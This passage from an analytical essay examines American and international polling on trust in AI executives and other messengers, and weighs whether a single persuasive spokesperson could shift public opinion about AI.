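News reports differ on how many people distrust Altman. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* gives about 75 percent, while The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) gives roughly 70 percent. Wilkins's figure of 69 percent is probably right, because TechSpot reports that 31 percent trust him, and the two figures add up to exactly 100.

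The numbers add up the same way for all six leaders with two exact figures, which suggests that respondents could not answer "don't know," or that the published results left those answers out. This matters a lot for someone like Amodei, because a person who has never heard of him and has to choose will probably not say they trust him.

When Morning Consult asked American adults in March and April 2026 whether they trusted Anthropic to do the right thing, 73 percent chose "don't know / no opinion," 17 percent trusted the company at least somewhat and 9 percent did not. OpenAI was better known, with 32 percent trusting it, 23 percent distrusting it and 44 percent giving no opinion. More people trusted each company than distrusted it, but among young adults, those who distrusted the company's head outnumbered those who trusted him by more than two to one in both cases.

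"Don't know" answers can't explain all of that difference. The CNBC poll asked about chief executives rather than companies, and it covered only young adults. Generation Z had the least trust in AI brands of any generation in Morning Consult's data. The CNBC poll also came just after news of the Hugging Face incident. Almost everyone has heard of Musk and Zuckerberg, and about 70 percent distrusted them too, so obscurity doesn't explain the ranking either. Still, it is safer to conclude from the poll that few young Americans actively trust these leaders than that three-quarters have considered Amodei and rejected him.

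The table can't show how warnings, or any other habit of speech, affect trust, because the nine people in it differ in so many ways. Nadella, who seldom talks about catastrophe, scored highest, and Amodei, who talks about it most, scored lower than Altman. But Pichai also seldom talks about it, and he scored about the same as Amodei. The two lowest scores belong to leaders of Palantir, whose software helps immigration authorities find people to deport and helps the military choose targets.

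In *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), YouGov avoided the problem of unfamiliar names by asking on November 13 about AI leaders as a group. But people then answer about whichever leader comes to mind, who may well be Musk. In Morning Consult's May survey, 12 percent agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, while 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60 percent agreed with neither, which is consistent with a public that has not made up its mind about most of these leaders.

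### Scientists, friends and family

Morning Consult polled 1,501 U.S. adults in late May 2026 for the Washington AI Network, a forum whose annual gala sponsors include Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54 percent trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, the highest share for any group. The share was 47 percent for the general public, 41 percent for state governments and 36 percent for Congress.

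The network contrasts the scientists' 54 percent with the 13 percent who trusted AI company chief executives. That exaggerates the gap, because the 13 percent includes only people who trusted them "a lot." While 34 percent did not trust them at all, about half gave some other answer. When the pollsters asked whose judgment on regulation people would trust more, 34 percent chose their member of Congress, 26 percent chose an AI company's chief executive, and 40 percent were not sure.

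The word "independent" is probably important. In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study, researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center compared Americans' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Americans viewed AI scientists most negatively, largely because they worried about the unintended consequences of AI scientists' work. But opinions of AI scientists were less politically divided than opinions of climate scientists, so an AI researcher may start with less trust but be able to gain it from both parties. Hinton and Bengio are hard to place because they are independent of the companies but helped create the technology.

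People have the most confidence in those closest to them. Morning Consult's May 6 survey asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly and subtracted the share who said no from the share who said yes:

| Who | Net trust to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|
| Yourself | +16 |
| Your family members | +7 |
| Your friends | +5 |
| Healthcare providers and hospitals | −1 |
| AI companies | −14 |
| Large tech companies | −18 |
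| News organizations | −22 |
| The federal government | −28 |

These figures fit the two-step flow, but they are only indirect evidence about persuasion, because people can trust a sister to use a chatbot sensibly without trusting her opinion about whether AI is dangerous. They also put the executives' problem in proportion, since AI companies scored badly but better than the journalists who report on them and the government that might regulate them. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people have a negative opinion of AI firms but dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more.

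Some Americans trust the industry. In the May 6 survey, net trust in AI companies was +11 among people earning $100,000 or more and −22 among those earning less than $50,000. In the Washington AI Network's poll, the 18 percent of respondents who used AI several times a day preferred a chief executive's judgment on regulation to Congress's by 44 to 34 percent. Using AI may have made them more trusting, as using computers at work may once have done, or they may have used it more because they already trusted the industry.

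## Does AI lack a persuasive narrator, and would one change opinion?

Some of AI's supporters think its advocates have a good case but argue it poorly. If they are right, a speaker as gifted as Jobs could change public opinion. Their critics reply that Americans already know AI well enough and object to what companies are doing with it. Poll results mostly support the critics, though they also suggest that bad personal experiences explain little of the dislike.

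### The search for a pitchman

In *AI's Pitchman Problem* (January 2026), an issue of his newsletter Spyglass, Siegler argued that AI needs its own Steve Jobs. He wrote that the industry's poor image in the United States "starts at the top" with the people selling the products. Sam Altman had been doing most of the selling, and Siegler thought this was causing a lot of backlash, "fairly or not". He wondered whether Demis Hassabis, or Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, would appeal to more people. Jensen Huang seemed the closest to a Jobs, but his company, Nvidia, sells its AI chips to other companies. Siegler also thought software is harder to pitch than a device, a difficulty no speaker could remove.

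The technology talk show TBPN made a similar argument that month. TBPN Digest's *AI needs a Steve Jobs* (2026) says Altman had said that, with enough computing power, AI might figure out how to cure cancer. A Jobs-like version would say that humans might use AI to figure it out. The show favored Hassabis, who has a Nobel Prize and no famous quotations about catastrophe, though he lost some of that advantage in September when he joined the executives who wanted to slow down. He also reaches far fewer people than Altman or Musk.

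The new wording presents people as in charge of the technology, as Jobs's bicycle metaphor did. But that description is less accurate for AI than it was for the Macintosh, and anyone who has heard of the Hugging Face incident has a reason to doubt it.

By September 28, Siegler thought the situation was far more out of control. He wrote that Huang, Satya Nadella and Mark Zuckerberg had all tried to improve AI's image, but nothing they did seemed to be working, at least in the United States. *Saturday Night Live* was making fun of Dario Amodei. These failures could mean that the industry still hasn't found the right person, or that the right person wouldn't help much. Siegler's argument is hard to disprove, because its supporters can say that any speaker who fails was less persuasive than Steve Jobs.

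Some executives agree with the diagnosis. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) reports that in August Altman criticized the industry for dwelling on extinction and lost jobs. He wanted to talk about personal freedom and the chance to start a small business. After the November elections exposed public hostility to AI and its data centers, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt told Axios, "Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits," as quoted in TechRadar's *‘Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits'*.

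In March, Schmidt (2026) had given a more practical explanation in *Fortune*. He said that AI was becoming polarizing because many Americans believed it was raising their electric bills, and he argued that large technology companies should supply their own power. He chairs Bolt, a data-center business, so he had a commercial interest in the subject. Still, households that expect higher bills will want to know who will pay them, and they won't learn that from a better speech about curing cancer.

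### The graduates who booed

Schmidt has also tried talking about the positives. In the spring of 2026, graduates at the University of Arizona heckled him for praising a world dominated by AI, according to the Brookings Institution commentary *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026). At Middle Tennessee State University, the head of a record label told booing graduates to "deal with it".

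A noisy minority can disrupt a ceremony, but Stewart and Tanner also cite surveys of Generation Z, people born between 1997 and 2012. About half use generative AI at least once a week. Among those with jobs, 48 percent say the risks of AI at work outweigh the benefits, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Members of Generation Z also worry about their ability to think and about their friendships, and they grew up with social media, which most Americans now think has been bad for the country. Technology executives had already softened their predictions of mass layoffs. Stewart and Tanner think the executives have misdiagnosed the problem, and that only binding protections for workers, creative work and the environment will win back trust.

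They explain the distrust well but give no example of regulation overcoming it. Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent. Congress gave reactor safety to a separate regulator in 1974, but most public support for new plants still disappeared within a decade.

Edelman (2025), a public relations firm, tested both remedies in a survey of about 1,000 people in each of five countries. It asked whether various changes would make people more enthusiastic about generative AI or more likely to use it. These are some of the American answers:

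| Change | Would increase enthusiasm or use |
|---|---|
| More evidence that AI is having a positive effect on the country | 64% |
| More openness about possible errors in AI's answers | 59% |
| More direct benefits in their own lives | 58% |
| An income safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI | 54% |
| Regulators they fully trusted | 54% |
| Fewer media stories about AI nightmare scenarios | 38% |

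Fewer frightening stories, which is close to what Altman and Schmidt want, came last of the 13 changes on the full list. A firm that sells publicity had little reason to hope for that result. Government protection ranked higher, although only 25 percent of Americans trusted regulators to tell the truth about AI, slightly fewer than trusted chief executives. The most popular change was evidence that AI benefits the country, which a good communicator could help present if such evidence existed. People were guessing how they would react, so the order of the answers is more useful than the percentages.

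TechRadar replied to Schmidt that millions of people have used ChatGPT or Google's Gemini and can appreciate the benefits while disliking other things about AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, ridiculed executives for thinking that "feel-good razzle-dazzle" would solve the problem. Both are right that the public isn't ignorant of AI. But across Edelman's five countries, only 18 percent of the AI users who reject its growing use said they had personally had a very bad experience with it. The rest must have formed their opinion partly from what they expect AI to do to their jobs or their town and from what other people have told them, and a speaker can influence expectations more easily than memories.

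### Concern and use have both grown

In 2021, 37 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and in 2026 the figure was 52 percent. The national figure has hardly changed since 2023, but opinion has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. The last column comes from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a yearly survey with Bentley University on whether AI does more harm than good.

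| Year | All adults more concerned than excited | Ages 18–29 more concerned | Ages 50–64 more concerned | Ages 18–29 who see more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 30% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 27% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 36% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 47% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Both groups could hear the same executives, so bad marketing alone can't explain the split, though it could explain part of it. Amodei's best-known warning was about entry-level office jobs, which matter much more to a 23-year-old than to someone close to retirement. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026,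 though a slow job market could also explain that increase.

AI use was growing at the same time. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent in a year, while the share who said they had never used AI fell from 33 to 27 percent. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Public's Love-Hate Relationship With AI* (2026) reports that half of American adults now use a chatbot, more than double the share in 2023, and that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May. Yet in an NBC News poll of registered voters that spring, described by Fortune (2026), 26 percent had a positive view of AI and 46 percent a negative one, a worse result than for any other subject in the poll except the Democratic Party and Iran.

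Andrew Ng predicted in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It* that distrust would slow the adoption of AI. Use of AI might have grown even faster if more people had trusted it, but distrust has clearly not stopped the growth.

These trends don't show that using AI makes people dislike it. In Edelman's survey, trust in AI in Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States was at least 36 points higher among people who said it had significantly improved their understanding of complex ideas than among those who said it had made no real difference. People who trust a tool may use it more and give it more credit, so the gap doesn't prove that helpful experiences create trust.

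Gallup's results suggest another reason why a demonstration might fail to win people over. Between 2023 and 2026, fewer Americans said that AI was worse than a person at driving a car or giving medical or financial advice. Yet the share of all adults who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2026, after a dip to 31 percent in 2025. The better a machine does a job, the more easily it can replace the person doing it, so a promoter who proves how capable AI is may make some of the audience more anxious.

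Another problem with the comparison to Jobs is that he needed customers, which AI companies already have. They lack acceptance from the people who would live near their data centers. In a Gallup poll that May, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a new AI data center in their area, and Ng mentions local protests that brought down Google's plan for one in Indiana. This opposition is closer to the nuclear industry's problem, and a brilliant product launch would do little to solve it.

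### Why is China so much keener?

In Edelman's October 2025 survey, 54 percent of people in China said they embraced the growing use of AI, compared with 17 percent of Americans. Ten percent of Chinese respondents and 49 percent of Americans rejected it. If a persuasive narrator could produce a difference like that, the United States would gain a lot from finding one.

| | China | Brazil | Germany | Britain | United States |
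|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace the growing use of AI | 54% | 35% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Trust AI researchers to tell the truth about it | 87% | 72% | 55% | 60% | 53% |
| Trust chief executives to do so | 83% | 54% | 33% | 32% | 27% |
| Trust friends and family to do so | 88% | 69% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| Expect people like them to be left behind by AI | 26% | 32% | 49% | 58% | 54% |

A single communicator doesn't seem to explain the Chinese answers. At least 80 percent of Chinese respondents trusted each kind of messenger Edelman asked about, including journalists and online influencers. They trusted chief executives about as much as their friends and family, whereas Americans trusted friends and family far more.

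The gap in trust between China and the United States also predates the fame of most of today's AI celebrities. Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* (2023) gives Edelman figures from that February, when ChatGPT was less than three months old and few Americans had heard of Altman or Amodei. In China, 72 percent of people trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. The American figure was still 32 percent in October 2025.

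Differences between countries make a missing narrator look even less likely as the cause. Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024) reports that people in nine developed countries, including Ireland and Australia, rejected the growing use of AI by about three to one. In China, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, far more people accepted it than resisted it. For a narrator to explain this split, all six of those countries would need to have had a gifted speaker for AI and none of the nine developed ones could have had one, which is very unlikely.

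A simpler explanation is that people welcome AI where they expect to gain from it. In Edelman's survey, 73 percent of respondents in China thought generative AI would lift people out of poverty rather than push them into it, and 71 percent thought it would improve most people's working lives. The American figures were 33 and 40 percent. Even among the best-paid quarter of Americans, 47 percent expected people like them to be left behind. The survey can't show where these expectations come from, but they may reflect how people in each country have fared economically over the past few decades.

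Part of the gap may also come from how people answer surveys. Among Chinese respondents who trusted AI, 85 percent agreed that it was being forced on them whether they wanted it or not, compared with 48 percent of Americans who trusted it. Chinese respondents may be more inclined to agree with survey statements in general, or less willing to criticize a technology their government promotes. Either tendency would make the real difference smaller than 37 points, though probably not small.

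Soares moved his Harvard audience's estimates of the danger by an average of 6 points in about an hour. If a promoter could shift the opinion of every adult in the United States by as much, and the effect lasted, that would close about a sixth of the gap with China. This comparison gives only an idea of scale because the two surveys measure different things, but it is a generous estimate of a promoter's effect because no speaker reaches everyone.

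### Six people and the five tests

Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), an April 2026 poll of 2,000 adults, gives the first good evidence of how well Americans know the people who speak for AI. It found that 31 percent were not familiar with Altman, 45 percent with Huang, and 50 percent with Amodei. Only 2 percent were unfamiliar with Elon Musk, but 47 percent viewed him unfavorably and 34 percent favorably.

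These results support the suspicion that the CNBC poll of young adults, which TechSpot reported, made Amodei look more disliked than he was. Verasight let people say they did not know him, and the few with an opinion were almost evenly divided.

The table applies the five tests to three promoters and three warners. The promoters' figures in the first two columns come from Verasight, and the other entries draw on earlier polls and events. Amodei could appear in either group, but he runs a company that sells AI.

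| | Widely known? | Trusted beyond own camp? | Repeated by others? | Something concrete to show? | Change traced to them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promoters** | | | | | |
| Altman | Yes, by 69% | No: 18% favorable, 28% unfavorable | Yes, but often for his warnings | Yes, ChatGPT | None found in opinion |
| Huang | By 55% | Somewhat: 18% favorable, 12% unfavorable, before the scandal | Unclear | Chips that few people ever see | None found in opinion |
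| Amodei | By 50% | Divided: 12% favorable, 13% unfavorable | Yes, mainly on lost jobs | Yes, Claude | Other executives endorsed his call to slow down |
| **Warners** | | | | | |
| Hinton | In the press; no poll of recognition | Partly: independent, but some peers disagree | Yes, his nickname and his 10% estimate | Mostly comparisons | No lasting change in polls |
| Yudkowsky | Wrote a bestseller; no poll of recognition | Unknown | Yes, by Soares and other campaigners | An argument, not an event | None found in national polls |
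| Coxon | Briefly: 150 million views of one post | Politicians in both parties responded | Yes, very widely | His own resignation | Some statements in Congress, no law |

None of the six passes all five tests. Altman comes closest among the promoters on fame and having something to show, but more people dislike him than like him. Huang had the best balance of favorable to unfavorable opinion, but he offered the least that an ordinary person could try. Coxon's post had the clearest effect, but a single post doesn't make him a narrator unless people keep repeating his account for years.

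Hassabis might do better than any of the promoters here, but the CNBC poll left him out, so his supporters can't yet show it.

### What stands in the way of a single voice

Von Braun appeared on television when most viewers had only a few channels, and by Ley's estimate a quarter of the country watched the same film. Reaching that share of the country at once is much harder now, and people who do hear a speaker may judge him along party lines. Democrats trusted AI companies more than Republicans did in the 2024 Edelman figures, by 38 percent to 24 percent. By May 2026, Republicans were more likely to trust most of these companies, according to Axios (2026), which publishes a yearly ranking of corporate reputations with the polling firm Harris. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

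The two parties' experience with AI can't easily explain that change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) shows that Democrats used AI about as often as Americans in general that winter. Axios links the shift to the change of president. A promoter close to the White House could therefore gain one party's trust and lose the other's, then see the parties switch positions after an election.

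AI's best-known speakers also want different things, whereas von Braun, Ley and Bonestell disagreed about little that mattered to a reader of *Collier's*. AI's promoters compete for the same customers. In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that angered Altman, who called the company "dishonest" and "authoritarian", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). Siegler had predicted the previous month that the game's AI commercials probably wouldn't help the industry's image.

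Individual executives also give mixed messages. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes Altman comparing AI's developers to scientists who look at their creation and ask, "what have we done?" In August he complained that the industry talked too much about extinction. Siegler joked in *AI's Mixed Messages • Siri AI's Potential Developer Problem* that the future is so bright because rogue AI agents will set off a nuclear blast. An executive who believes in both the benefits and the danger can't honestly leave one out, so the messages will probably stay mixed.

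Finally, most Americans have tried AI for themselves. Nobody who watched "Man in Space" had been into orbit, so von Braun had little competition in describing it. A student who uses a chatbot every day has seen it both save an evening's work and invent a quotation. She may still know very little about the risk of losing control of a more powerful system. Few people have any experience of that risk, which makes it easier for warners to get people to listen, but also means that most listeners have no experience to check the warning against.

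In Futurism's *Does Not Computer*, Huang blames "doomers" for spreading a negative "narrative" about AI. His complaint would be easier to believe if the warnings had one narrator, but they come from scientists, a pope, former employees and the executives themselves, who disagree about what the danger is.

### When the chief speaker falls

Jensen Huang, Siegler's closest candidate, resigned ten months later, in November. Bell (2026), in *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*, connects the resignation with an international scandal. The scandal had no bearing on whether AI is safe or useful, and there is no sign yet that it changed what people think of AI. But few people had got their opinion of AI from Huang. If he had been to AI what von Braun was to spaceflight, many would have heard about the technology and the scandal from the same news report.

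NVIDIA quickly found a stand-in for Jensen Huang and expected no interruption to its business, but Wall Street analysts told CBS News that losing him would hurt the company (*Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rival companies*, 2026). A cause that loses its spokesperson has no board to appoint a replacement, and the public's trust doesn't pass to whoever speaks next.

The risk grows with time. Suppose a leading speaker has a 10 percent chance each year of a scandal or a badly wrong forecast. The chance of at least one within ten years is

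1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65

or about two in three. The 10 percent is only an illustration, but a narrator who talks about a fast-moving technology every week has many chances to be wrong. For Sagan, the forecast about Kuwait's oil fires was enough.

The space program survived the damage to von Braun's reputation, though, because people could judge it by its results. AI's promoters can likewise point to benefits that people see for themselves, such as a better diagnosis. But people who warn that AI could cause human extinction are asking for action before any event has proved them right, so they would lose the most if the public came to associate their whole case with one person.

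It is also far from clear that the public would benefit from a great persuader for AI, even if the industry would, because a talent for persuasion is no evidence of being right. Edison was as famous as any living inventor when he tried to have alternating current banned, and it was fortunate that he failed. Nobody yet knows whether Hinton is right that AI carries a 10 percent risk of human extinction. If he is, a promoter who made Americans as comfortable with AI as people in China say they are could do enormous harm. But if the danger is a fantasy, as Jerry Kaplan thinks, someone equally persuasive who warned against AI could delay valuable medicines by years.

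Many less famous speakers might serve people better than one famous narrator. In Edelman's survey, 50 percent of American employees trusted their own chief executive to tell the truth about AI, while only 27 percent of Americans trusted chief executives in general. Edelman concludes that people don't want leaders to tell them how good AI is and would rather find out from their peers and by using it. That works better for learning about AI's benefits than its dangers. A colleague can show someone how to summarize a report but probably knows no more than they do about whether an AI model could escape human control. To learn about the dangers, people need scientists who can examine the models and report what they find, including when it is reassuring.

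A warning can outlast the person who made it famous, as Carson's did. After she died in 1964, other scientists and environmental groups kept making the case against DDT until the 1972 ban.
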